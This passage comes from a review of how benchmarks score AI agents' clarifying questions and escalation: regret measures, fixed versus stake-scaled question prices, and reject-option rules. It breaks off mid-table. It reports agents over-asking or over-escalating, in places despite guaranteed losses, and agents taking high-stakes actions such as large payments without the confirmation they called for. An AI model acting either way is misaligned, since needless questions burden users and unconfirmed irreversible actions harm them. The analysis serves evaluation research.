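An agent's cost-weighted success also depends on how hard the tasks are. A score of 0.6 might be excellent for very ambiguous requests and poor for easy ones. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, address this with RegretBench, which compares the agent with a reference strategy on the same request. Each request has several plausible meanings. "Where is the City-County Building?", for example, could refer to buildings in different cities. The agent talks to a simulated user who has one meaning in mind, and then answers. Its score is

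reward = 1 if it identifies the right meaning, otherwise 0 − token cost − penalties

The token cost is a fixed deduction for each token, a word or piece of a word, that the agent writes. The penalties apply to questions that don't help distinguish the meanings, questions asked after the meaning is clear, and failure to commit to an answer. The agent also loses points when the user's reply is vague, contradictory or off topic, even if the question was sensible.

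The reference strategy comes from a planning program that works directly with the benchmark's list of possible meanings and the features that separate them. Ta and colleagues define

regret = reward of the reference strategy − reward of the agent

normalized regret = regret ÷ (reward of the reference strategy − reward of the best immediate answer)

The denominator of the second fraction is the most that clarification could have gained on that request, as measured by the reference strategy. If the reference scores 0.95, an immediate answer 0.35 and the agent 0.65, regret is 0.30 and normalized regret is 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, so the agent missed half of the possible gain. A normalized regret of 0 means the agent did as well as the reference, 1 means it did no better than answering immediately, and anything higher means it would have done better not to ask.

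Normalizing gives great weight to requests where clarification could hardly help. If an immediate answer already scores 0.85, the same regret of 0.30 becomes 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3, so a few such requests can outweigh many ordinary ones in an average. The choice of measure also changes which model comes first. GPT-4.1 has slightly lower regret than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.337 versus 0.340), but Gemini has lower normalized regret.

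These are some of the results on questions of fact, with a cooperative simulated user and at most five questions:

| Model | Right meaning | Questions per request | Token cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 79.6% | 1.15 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
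| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

(In the rows for Grok and the two K2 models, the published costs and penalties don't quite account for the reward.)

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning equally often, but Llama asked nearly one more question per request and scored 0.22 lower. About half of that gap comes from token cost and half from penalties. On the normalized measure, Llama scored only slightly higher than an agent that answers without asking, even though it found the right meaning about four times in five.

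Ta and colleagues also tried three models on product searches, where a request could match several products. They say Llama 4 Maverick struck the best balance between finding the product and limiting the cost of questions. But its normalized regret was 0.99, so its questions brought almost no net gain over an immediate recommendation. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01, so both would have done better not to ask at these question costs.

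### Tokens and the user's burden

Token counts are easy to collect and hard to dispute, and a long message takes longer to read. But they leave out the effort of answering, which can be considerable even when the question is short. RegretBench applies no penalty for the words the user has to write. Word counts also poorly predicted which conversations Zhang and colleagues' annotators found tiring.

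The token penalty also applies to the final answer, which is what the user wanted. K2-V2 asked a question in about one request in 500, yet its token penalty in the table is higher than that of GPT-4.1, which asked more than one question per request. K2-Think V2 lost about 1.1 points per question, more than ten times as much as GPT-4.1, probably because it wrote out long reasoning. That reasoning may be expensive for the company running the model, but a user doesn't have to read it. A developer could raise the model's score by shortening the reasoning and keeping all four questions.

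The simulated user's behavior also affects the score. When Ta and colleagues replaced the cooperative user with one who sometimes gave contradictory answers, Llama 4 Maverick still found the right meaning about 77% of the time. But its reward fell from 0.56 to 0.49 because it asked an average of 2.5 questions instead of 1.6, even though the extra questions may have been necessary.

### Showing the trade-off instead of choosing a price

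An evaluator can avoid deciding how much to subtract for each question by plotting task performance against user involvement. Each point is an agent, or one setting of an agent. One agent dominates another if it performs at least as well with no more involvement, and is better on at least one of the two. The agents that no other agent dominates form the Pareto frontier, and the reader can choose among them.

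In the RegretBench results above, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning dominates Llama 4 Scout, with about the same success and one fewer question. No positive penalty per question would make Llama the better choice. The choice between Grok and Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on the user. Gemini is right 4.3 percentage points more often and asks 0.23 more questions, a gain of about 19 points per extra question. Gemini is the better choice for someone who would give up less than that to avoid a question. Grok also narrowly dominates GPT-4.1 on this graph, although GPT-4.1 has the higher reward, so the order depends on whether burden is measured in tokens or questions.

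A frontier can include options that are not the best at any price. Zhang and colleagues' budget of three questions came close but was never the best. It scored higher than a budget of two and used less attention than unlimited asking, so neither dominates it. A user with limited attention might still choose it, but would never find it by trying different prices.

Penalties can cause a different problem in training. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, first trained agents on task reward minus a fixed penalty for each action that involved the user. With larger penalties, the agents involved the user less but also completed fewer tasks, and no setting improved the overall trade-off. Yao and colleagues explain that the penalty discouraged exploration and that the reward came too rarely to help the agent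 much in learning to gather information well. A penalty that is reasonable for scoring a finished agent may therefore work poorly for training one.

Their alternative, BAO, drops the general penalty. It first trains the model on example conversations that show it how to keep track of what it has learned, revise wrong assumptions and plan its next steps. Reinforcement learning then penalizes particular bad habits, such as going back to the user twice in a row without gathering information in between. These are results for a model with 4 billion parameters on a puzzle in which the agent works out a hidden mathematical function:

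| Training | Solved with one answer allowed | Solved with two | Solved by the end | Share of actions involving the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL, an earlier method | 24% | 41% | 53% | 38% |
| BAO | 27% | 54% | 69% | 21% |
| BAO without the penalties for bad habits | 33% | 46% | 72% | 38% |

BAO beats the earlier method at every number of answers shown, so comparing the two methods doesn't require setting a price. Of the two versions of BAO, the one without penalties is better if the user will check only one answer, and the full version is better if the user will check two.

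The last column is harder to interpret because it is a proportion. An agent that interrupts the user three times in six actions has a rate of 50%. If it adds six searches, the rate drops to 25%, though the user is still interrupted three times. Counting how many tasks the agent solves within a given number of user-involved actions avoids this problem.

Yao and colleagues also define user involvement narrowly, counting only the answers that an agent submits for checking. In two of their three tasks, the agent can ask yes-or-no questions about a hidden story or object without a penalty, because they class these questions as interactions with the environment. BAO's agents spent a larger share of their actions gathering information than the earlier method's did. If a person had to answer those questions, BAO could increase the number of clarifying questions while appearing to reduce the burden.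 The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn to submit fewer careless guesses, but it doesn't test whether they can learn to ask people fewer questions.

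## Whether one price per question works when stakes differ

Most benchmarks that charge for questions score a failed task as 0, whether the agent saved a report under the wrong name or deleted the only copy of a company's records. The user can rename the report in seconds but may never get the records back.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability p, and a wrong guess costs the user L. Acting on the guess then loses p × L on average. Asking costs the user c in time and attention. If the answer settles the matter, nothing else is lost, so the agent should ask when

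p × L > c, which is the same as p > c ÷ L.

If an interruption costs $2 and ordering the wrong shirt costs $10 in postage and trouble, the agent should ask when its guess has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If booking the wrong flight costs $400, the threshold is 0.5%.

Now score the same choice by cost-weighted success, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Acting on the guess earns 1 − p on average, and asking earns 1 − price. The agent therefore scores higher by asking when

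p > price.

This rule doesn't include the stakes. It matches the user's rule on every task only if the price always equals c ÷ L. If every question burdens the user equally, L must therefore be the same on all tasks.

A fixed price therefore implies that every failure loses the same amount, c ÷ price. If c is $2, a price of 0.05 implies a loss of $40 per failure. Horvitz similarly pointed out that when users set LookOut's thresholds directly, any threshold they choose implies a set of utilities, even if nobody has written them down.

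### From Chow's rule to language-model agents

Designers of pattern-recognition programs faced the same choice decades ago. A program that reads handwritten digits, for example, can decline a doubtful case and leave it to a person. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for deciding when to decline. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) reports that in 1957 Chow had already derived the best classifier for a fixed penalty on declining, and that a fixed penalty is still the most common approach.

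In the basic version, a correct answer has no penalty, an error has a penalty of 1, and declining has a fixed penalty between 0 and 1. The program should decline when its chance of error is greater than the penalty for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a penalty of 0.2 for declining, in which the program chooses a class only if it is more than 80% sure.

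This is the same rule that a fixed price per question gives an agent. It is correct when all errors are equally bad, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) notes that Chow's 1970 paper considered only that case. Later researchers extended the rule to losses of any size. The program then declines when p × L > c, where p is the chance that its best prediction is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the penalty for declining. Evaluators who charge a fixed price for every question are using the basic rule on tasks that may need the extended one.

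DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule for language-model agents that can either carry out their own decision or hand it to a person. Handing it over always costs the person's labor. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and the error cost if it is wrong. The two options are equally good when

accuracy = 1 − labor cost ÷ error cost.

The agent should hand the decision over below that accuracy, and any other threshold raises the expected cost. If an error costs four times as much as the labor, the threshold is 75%. Because accuracy is 1 − p, this is the asking rule in another form. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju caution that they assume both costs are known and fixed, though both may be uncertain or depend on the context. The threshold changes when the error cost changes from task to task.

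### Four tasks and three agents

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Each question costs the user $2, and the answer always settles the matter.

| Task | Chance the guess is wrong (p) | Loss if wrong (L) | Expected loss from guessing | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a file name | 0.40 | $1 | $0.40 | No |
| Buy a returnable shirt | 0.30 | $10 | $3 | Yes |
| Book a non-refundable flight | 0.05 | $400 | $20 | Yes |
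| Delete the only copy of some records | 0.01 | $50,000 | $500 | Yes |

A calibrated agent asks on the last three tasks and picks the file name itself. Compare it with an agent that always asks and one that never does. With a fixed price per question, their expected total scores are:

- **Calibrated:** 0.60 + 3 × (1 − price) = 3.60 − 3 × price
- **Always asks:** 4 − 4 × price
- **Never asks:** 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.95 + 0.99 = 3.24

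The calibrated agent outscores the always-ask agent only when the price per question is above 0.40, and outscores the never-ask agent only when the price is below 0.12. It therefore cannot rank first at any fixed price, and it ranks last at prices between 0.12 and 0.40.

| Price per question | Calibrated | Always asks | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.24 |
| 0.15 | 3.15 | 3.40 | 3.24 |
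| 0.30 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 3.24 |
| 0.50 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 3.24 |

*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) proves that any two systems that decline different shares of cases have a break-even price of this kind. The calibrated agent needs a price above one break-even price and below another, but here the first is higher than the second, so no single price meets both conditions.

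Changing how often each task appears wouldn't help. The calibrated agent and the agent that always asks differ only on file names, so their break-even price stays at 0.40 however many file names the test contains. The break-even price between the calibrated agent and the agent that never asks is the average p on the other three tasks, which can't be higher than 0.30.

The agent that does best under a fixed price can be worse for the user than any of these three. At a price of 0.10, an agent gets the highest possible score by asking about the file name and the shirt, then booking the flight and deleting the records without asking. It scores 3.74, compared with 3.60 for always asking and 3.30 for the calibrated agent. Its expected cost to the user is $2 + $2 + $20 + $500 = $524, which is 60 cents more than if it had asked nothing.

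A fixed price rewards questions about the most likely mistakes, but the user needs questions about the mistakes with the largest expected loss. In this example, a wrong file name is the most likely mistake but has the smallest expected loss. If the agent guessed file names correctly 99.5% of the time, any price between 0.005 and 0.01 would rank the calibrated agent first. A fixed price can therefore work when stakes differ, but it fails when some mistakes that aren't worth asking about are more likely than some that are. This is probably common, because people tend to give fuller instructions for a payment than for a file name.

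A question budget can fail in the same way. Franc and colleagues prove that a penalty for declining and a limit on how often the program may decline lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to decline the cases with the largest expected loss. An agent that may ask three questions across the four tasks will ask about the records, the flight and the shirt if it is trying to save the user money. If it is trying to complete as many tasks as possible, it will ask about the file name, the shirt and the flight, and delete the records on a guess.

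### Scoring losses in dollars

An evaluator could drop the success score and add up what each agent costs the user. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle for predictions, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The expected costs for the four tasks are:

- **Calibrated:** $0.40 + 3 × $2 = $6.40
- **Always asks:** 4 × $2 = $8.00
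- **Never asks:** $0.40 + $3 + $20 + $500 = $523.40

This ranking is right. Asking too much wastes $1.60 of the user's time, while never asking costs hundreds of dollars.

These averages are hard to measure because a test records actual losses, and nearly all of the $523.40 comes from one rare event. In 100 attempts at the deletion task, the agent that never asks has a 37% chance of making no mistake, and otherwise it loses at least $50,000.

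Rare losses can also hide the difference between a calibrated agent and a timid one. If both always ask before deleting anything, neither suffers a large loss and the $1.60 difference is easy to find. But if each forgets to ask before one deletion in 100, it loses $50,000 about once in every 10,000 runs of the four tasks, which adds about $5 to its average cost per run. An evaluator would then need roughly 800,000 runs of each agent to distinguish a $1.60 difference from chance variation in these losses. The benchmarks described so far have hundreds of tasks, or a few thousand at most.

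The evaluator could reduce the noise by charging the agent p × L whenever it guesses, whether or not the guess is wrong. That requires a good estimate of p for each task. Estimating a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,600 no-ask runs, and another model may have a different error rate.

*Proactive Service Agents* recommends that researchers either fix the weights for different costs in advance or report the costs separately. It also recommends weighting harm by severity. Listing needless questions separately from losses would keep a large loss from hiding a small difference in over-asking.

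### Scaling the price to the stakes

An evaluator can instead keep the 0-to-1 score and charge c ÷ L for a question. The price is then 2 for the file name, 0.2 for the shirt, 0.005 for the flight and 0.00004 for the records. On every task, asking raises the agent's score exactly when the user would want it to ask.

Over the four tasks, the calibrated agent scores highest, with 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.995 + 0.99996, or about 3.39. The agent that never asks scores 3.24, and the one that always asks scores about 1.79. A rare disaster can't dominate the totals because an agent never loses more than 1 point for a wrong guess.

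Researchers have used similar methods in other fields. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining to predict varies from case to case. *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning for detecting transfer fraud* derives a separate decision threshold for each bank transfer from that transfer's costs. Stakes are easier to estimate for bank transfers because each has a known amount.

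But the scaled price reverses the order of the other two agents. The agent that never asks scores much higher than the one that always asks, even though it makes the user lose about 65 times as much. Dividing by L makes every task count equally. An agent loses 1.6 points for a needless question about the file name but only about 0.01 for deleting the records without asking.

| Agent | Score at a fixed price of 0.10 | Expected cost to the user | Score with scaled prices |
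|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 3.30 | $6.40 | 3.39 |
| Always asks | 3.60 | $8.00 | 1.79 |
| Never asks | 3.24 | $523.40 | 3.24 |
| Asks only about the file name and shirt | 3.74 | $524.00 | 1.74 |

Scaled prices are good for checking whether an agent makes each decision correctly, but they don't show which of two flawed agents does more harm. An evaluator who wants to know both should also publish the expected cost.

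Someone also has to state L for every task. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that error costs are usually unknown. Its method works without knowing them by limiting how often the program may decline cases in each of two classes. An evaluator could likewise set separate question limits for purchases, deletions and file names, but would still have to judge the stakes to choose those limits.

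The estimates of L needn't be precise, though. With c at $2, the right decision changes only when L crosses 2 ÷ p, which is $5 for the file name, about $7 for the shirt, $40 for the flight and $200 for the records. An evaluator could value the records at $1,000 instead of $50,000 and still conclude that the agent should ask. The shirt is the closest case, and an agent that guesses when it should ask costs the user only $1 on average. Using only three rough values for L, $1, $20 and $1,000, would give the right decision on all four tasks.

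### Where the rule's assumptions can fail

Questions differ in cost. One that holds up work overnight might cost $30 instead of $2. At that cost, the agent should guess on the flight, where the expected loss from guessing is $20, and still ask about the records. The rule handles this if c is the cost of the particular question. A question's cost can also depend on how many interruptions came before it.

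Differences in what questions cost could make a fixed price correct, but only if the cost rose in proportion to the stakes. Franc and colleagues raise another difficulty, that the cost of declining and the cost of an error may be in different units. Comparing the minutes a question takes with the money a wrong booking loses requires someone to decide what a minute of the user's time is worth.

**The answer may not settle the matter.** If the chance of a mistake is still q after the answer, the agent should ask when

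(p − q) × L > c.

This is a simple case of the value of information. Suppose the shopper isn't sure of their own size, and their answer lowers the chance of a wrong shirt only from 30% to 12%. The answer then saves $1.80 on average, so it isn't worth a $2 question.

Confirmation requests have the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved 55% of unsafe actions when they saw only a short description. If that rate applied to the deletion, asking would lower the chance of a wrong deletion from 1% to 0.55% and save $225 on average. The question would be well worth $2, but it would leave an expected loss of $275, so the user would still need a backup.

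**The agent may misjudge p.** As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, a program with an 80% threshold makes the same choice at 88% and at 96%. The shirt has the same threshold, so a rough estimate of p is usually enough. For the records, the threshold is 99.996%. If the agent overestimates its accuracy by one percentage point, it puts p at 100% and deletes the records without asking. This raises its expected cost over the four tasks from $6.40 to $504.40.

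DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises when a model consistently overestimates or underestimates its own accuracy. When the stakes are high, overestimating is the more serious error, because underestimating can cost the user at most one needless $2 question. They also found overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and test condition they examined.

Long tasks may make the problem worse. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a simple baseline that used the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only at later steps. Overconfidence could do the most damage at those steps, because purchases and other final commitments often come late in a task.

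*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. A comparable safeguard for agents would assume at least a 1% chance of error before any irreversible action. If a question costs $2, the agent would ask whenever a mistake in such an action could cost more than $200, however confident it was.

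**The agent may have other options.** Horvitz suggested that an uncertain program can often do less, but do it correctly. In the deletion task, the agent could move the records to a folder the user can restore them from. If restoring them would cost $5, the expected loss falls from $500 to 5 cents, and the agent no longer needs to ask. An evaluation should therefore set L according to the action the agent takes, because a single L for the whole task would give no credit for choosing a safer action.

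**Expected loss may not reflect how much the user fears a severe loss.** A 1% chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of $500, but someone who would be ruined by that loss might pay more than $500 to avoid the risk. For this reason, *Proactive Service Agents* also forbids any action whose chance of causing a loss above a chosen amount exceeds a chosen tolerance. With an amount of $10,000 and a tolerance of 0.1%, the agent could not delete the records without asking, whatever the price of a question.

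### Confirmations owed because the decision is the user's

Under the asking rule, a confirmation request has value only for the mistakes it prevents. But the user may be entitled to make the decision even when the agent knows what they will say. Suppose the agent is certain that the user wants their records deleted. Then p and the expected loss are both 0, so the rule implies that the agent should never ask. The user may still reasonably expect to be consulted, just as a patient expects to be asked before an operation they are sure to accept.

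Raising the loss L can't solve this, since any loss multiplied by zero is still zero. The rule also implies that an agent should ask for permission less often as its guesses improve, but the user's right to decide doesn't depend on how well the agent predicts what the user will choose.

*Proactive Service Agents* treats authorization as a requirement that no benefit can outweigh. The agent keeps a record of what the user has permitted, including the objects and actions covered, the purpose, and when the permission expires. Only verified consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter this record, so a user's habit of accepting the agent's suggestions has no effect on it. If the agent doesn't know whether it has permission, it may ask for permission but may not act.

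A benchmark can apply this by not penalizing such confirmations and by checking, as AppWorld-UL does, that the agent asked for them. The check goes further than Zhang and colleagues' exemption for compulsory exchanges, which only removes the penalty.

The main objection is that almost any action could be said to need permission, and a user who has to approve everything will get little benefit from the agent. But a single permission can cover many actions, such as deleting anything in the downloads folder this week or spending up to $50 on groceries. *Proactive Service Agents* separates reading, drafting, reversible changes, messages to outsiders and irreversible commitments. Evaluators could use these categories to help decide which actions need permission, though reasonable people will disagree about some actions.

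Grading these confirmations separately doesn't make a fixed price work for the remaining tasks. Without the deletion, the calibrated agent beats the agent that never asks only at prices below 0.175, but it beats the agent that always asks only at prices above 0.40.

### The case for keeping a fixed price

A fixed price per question is simple. Anyone who knows an agent's success rate and question count can calculate its score, and a reader who dislikes the chosen price can substitute another. Two laboratories that use the same tasks and price can compare results without first agreeing on what the records are worth.

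Estimates of stakes also give developers more ways to favor their own agents. If the always-asking agent's developer valued a correct file name at $6 instead of $1, the expected loss from guessing it would rise to $2.40. Asking would then be worth the $2 price, and the agent would count as perfectly calibrated. A benchmark with 300 tasks would need 300 such estimates, many of them hard to check, whereas a fixed price is a single number that everyone can see.

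Many benchmarks also contain tasks of a single kind, such as software repairs, and don't specify the cost of a failure. If the stakes are roughly equal across tasks, a fixed price is the correct rule, and adding invented dollar values would only make the results less reliable.

These are good reasons to use a fixed price when comparing agents on similar tasks. But when tasks mix file names, purchases and deletions, the score isn't good evidence of calibrated deference, because an agent can earn the top score by asking about the wrong things, as the four-task example shows.

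An evaluator can keep much of the simplicity of a single price by sorting tasks into a few bands by stakes, then setting one price and publishing a separate score for each band. *Proactive Service Agents* similarly warns that a single leaderboard hides differences in risk. For the four tasks, the price could be 2 for file names, 0.2 for shirts, and 0.005 for both flights and deletions. The agent that always asks would lose to the calibrated agent only on file names, and the agent that never asks would lose to it in the other two bands. Developers could still argue about the bands, but they would have three prices to dispute instead of 300.

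## Testing whether agents ask more when mistakes cost more

Suppose asking is worthwhile on exactly 50 of 100 tasks. Agent A asks on those 50. Agent B flips a coin before each task to decide whether to ask, so it asks on about 25 of those 50 and wastes the user's time with questions on about 25 of the others. Both agents have an asking rate of about 50%, but B also guesses on about 25 tasks where it should have asked.

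A fair comparison must also account for ability, because a weaker agent guesses wrong more often. By the rule in the previous section, an agent should ask when pL ÷ c is above 1. Suppose a question costs the user $2, a stronger agent guesses wrong 10% of the time, and a weaker agent guesses wrong 30% of the time.

| Loss if the guess is wrong | pL ÷ c, stronger agent | pL ÷ c, weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
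| $2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| $10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $200 | 10 | 30 |

The stronger agent should ask on one of the three tasks and the weaker agent on two. If both do so, both are calibrated, but the weaker one would seem too cautious to anyone comparing only their asking rates. Real models differ at least this much. Pu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved many tasks unaided that GPT-5.2 never solved without asking.

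Task difficulty also distorts comparisons between runs of the same agent. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for simulated users, agents asked more often on tasks that they also failed with the original wording (31% against 26% on tasks that required an action). An evaluator who only compared runs with and without a question might conclude that asking caused the failures. *PersonaCUABench* therefore tested the effect of asking by intervention.

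*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes one way to separate caution from ability. Models first had to answer 1,000 questions, then got the same questions with the option to decline. The researchers used each model's confidence and the difficulty of each question to estimate the confidence level below which the model tended to decline.

### Escalation at different levels of accuracy

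DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured similar thresholds in decisions that a person could take over. They used records of real human decisions for four main tasks:

- whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking
- whether a lender would approve a loan
- whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a viewer would rate higher

The researchers tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate the decision to a person. To vary the chance of error, the researchers included a statistical hint, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They could then plot an escalation curve for each model, showing how often it escalated at each level of accuracy. Most conditions used 250 cases.

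Every model escalated less as accuracy (p) rose. To compare their caution, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. These runs didn't mention costs, so this accuracy reflects the model's default caution. The ideal value, from the formula in the previous section, is 1 − 1/R, where R is the error cost divided by the labor cost. The last column uses the same formula to give the R at which each model's default would be right.

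| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | R that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A value above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were always right. At a ratio of 4, where the ideal is 75%, Qwen3.5-397B came closest at 81%. Size didn't predict caution, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Some curves went up and down, so a straight line summarizes them only roughly.

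The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. These inferred estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged 75–80%. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were 97% accurate, yet it was one of the two most cautious models. A model can therefore be both overconfident and overly cautious, and the two tendencies partly cancel out in how often it asks.

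Good average calibration can be misleading too. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on some Wikipedia comments. A model like this will escalate too often in one kind of work and too rarely in another.

In a fifth task, six of the models escalated 68–98% of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty about the right answer. But these dilemmas are also matters of life and death, so the result can't show whether the models were responding to uncertainty or to stakes.

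### What changed the models' decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and measured how often the models made the lower-cost choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost ratio stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

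Qwen hardly benefited from either change alone. With reasoning, it made better predictions but also escalated less. Because this test used only one cost ratio, it doesn't show whether the models would become more cautious as the penalty for errors rose.

Fine-tuning gave clearer evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by R, and escalate if the result is above 1. At 80% accuracy and R = 10, the result is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the model should escalate. After training on three of the tasks, the model made almost no mistakes on any of the four, at values of R from 2 to 50.

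Without the hint, it made the right choice only about 84% of the time on the hotel and loan tasks, and 48–68% at a ratio of 4. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it correctly in the arithmetic. It had learned to apply the rule when given p and R, but not to estimate p.

### A policy that responds to a stated price

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to adjust to the price of a question. Its input contains two prices, one for each clarifying question and one for each word in the answer. Given an ambiguous question, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, the model can guess whether the user means the men's or women's team, answer for both, or ask. Its reward is what the researchers call cost-penalized accuracy:

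reward = accuracy (0 to 100) − price per question × questions − price per word × words in the answer

The researchers generated many conversations with a simulated user at different prices. For each pair of prices, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all possible meanings, then trained the model on the best conversations that used that sequence. Averaging across meanings keeps the model from learning to copy lucky guesses. The model could ask at most one question per conversation.

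The table shows how often models asked in AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, at each price.

| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B after training | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, told the prices | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told the prices | 24% | 34% | 50% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked questions twice as often when they carried a high penalty as when they carried none. On ambiguous questions, the Gemma model earned an average reward of −34.5 before training, or −20.1 if it first reasoned about the penalties, and 6.6 after training. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained model earned 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking one question.

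The model also adapted to prices it hadn't seen in training. Its asking rate at each new price was between its rates at the nearest training prices, so it hadn't just memorized a rate for each of the three training prices.

But the model often changed its behavior on the wrong questions, so its individual decisions responded to the price much less reliably than its overall asking rate did. When the price rose from 0 to 20, the model made the right change on 45% of the AmbigQA questions where the best strategy changed, and on 62% of the equivalent financial questions. About half of the changes it made were correct.

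### Following a stated price and inferring the stakes

In this experiment the prompt always stated the price of a question, and a wrong answer always lost the same number of points. Berant and colleagues leave inferring these costs to future work. Under the asking rule, raising the price tenfold changes the right decision in the same way as cutting the stakes to a tenth. But reading a price from the prompt is much easier than recognizing that a folder has no backup, so a model that does the first can still fail at the second.

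Many models don't act on the stated penalty for asking either. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly available models 2,291 multiple-choice questions and the option of consulting an expert. They varied the expert's accuracy and the penalty for consulting in 54 combinations. At the highest penalty, even a correct answer from the expert earned at most −0.5 points, while a wrong answer from the model itself earned 0. The models still asked on 21% to 94% of questions. In a broader test of 46 models, 16 clearly asked on more than half of the questions despite a guaranteed loss.

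The models struggled partly because they combined the numbers poorly. Given its own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, a model chose the better action only 59–69% of the time, when chance was 50%. When the researchers supplied the expected score of each action, the rate rose to 83–99.7%. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped, as it did in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study, but the researchers had turned it off in these models.

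Telling models that errors carry a higher penalty has also had mixed results. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty was so high that they should usually have declined. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an earlier study in which leading models declined more often as the penalty grew, though not in the way that would have maximized their scores.

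*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents infer stakes on their own. It gave coding agents vague instructions for managing software systems, and varied both the vagueness and the blast radius, meaning how much of the system a mistake could affect. Most agents acted less often as instructions became vaguer, but the blast radius made almost no difference. This suggests that agents respond more to uncertainty than to stakes.

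An earlier instruction can also lead an agent to act without asking when the stakes are high. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents during minor coding chores that they didn't need to check first, and the agents wrote notes about this for later sessions. A model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks, such as large payments. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in under 1% of the later tasks that called for confirmation. With the notes, it did so in about 80%, applying a real preference to tasks the user hadn't meant it to cover.

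### Choosing among executing, asking and refusing

Over-asking and under-asking are easier to see when evaluators report them separately. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, built a guard model that reviews each action an agent proposes and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. Their test contains 1,436 proposed actions, many of them in working office software such as file-sharing and password-management systems. Two language models labeled the right decision for each action, and the researchers checked every label in the test. They report:

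- **Over-ask rate:** of the actions the guard should simply execute, the share on which it asks.
- **Under-ask rate:** of the actions that need a question, the share it executes without asking.

| Guard | Correct decisions | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
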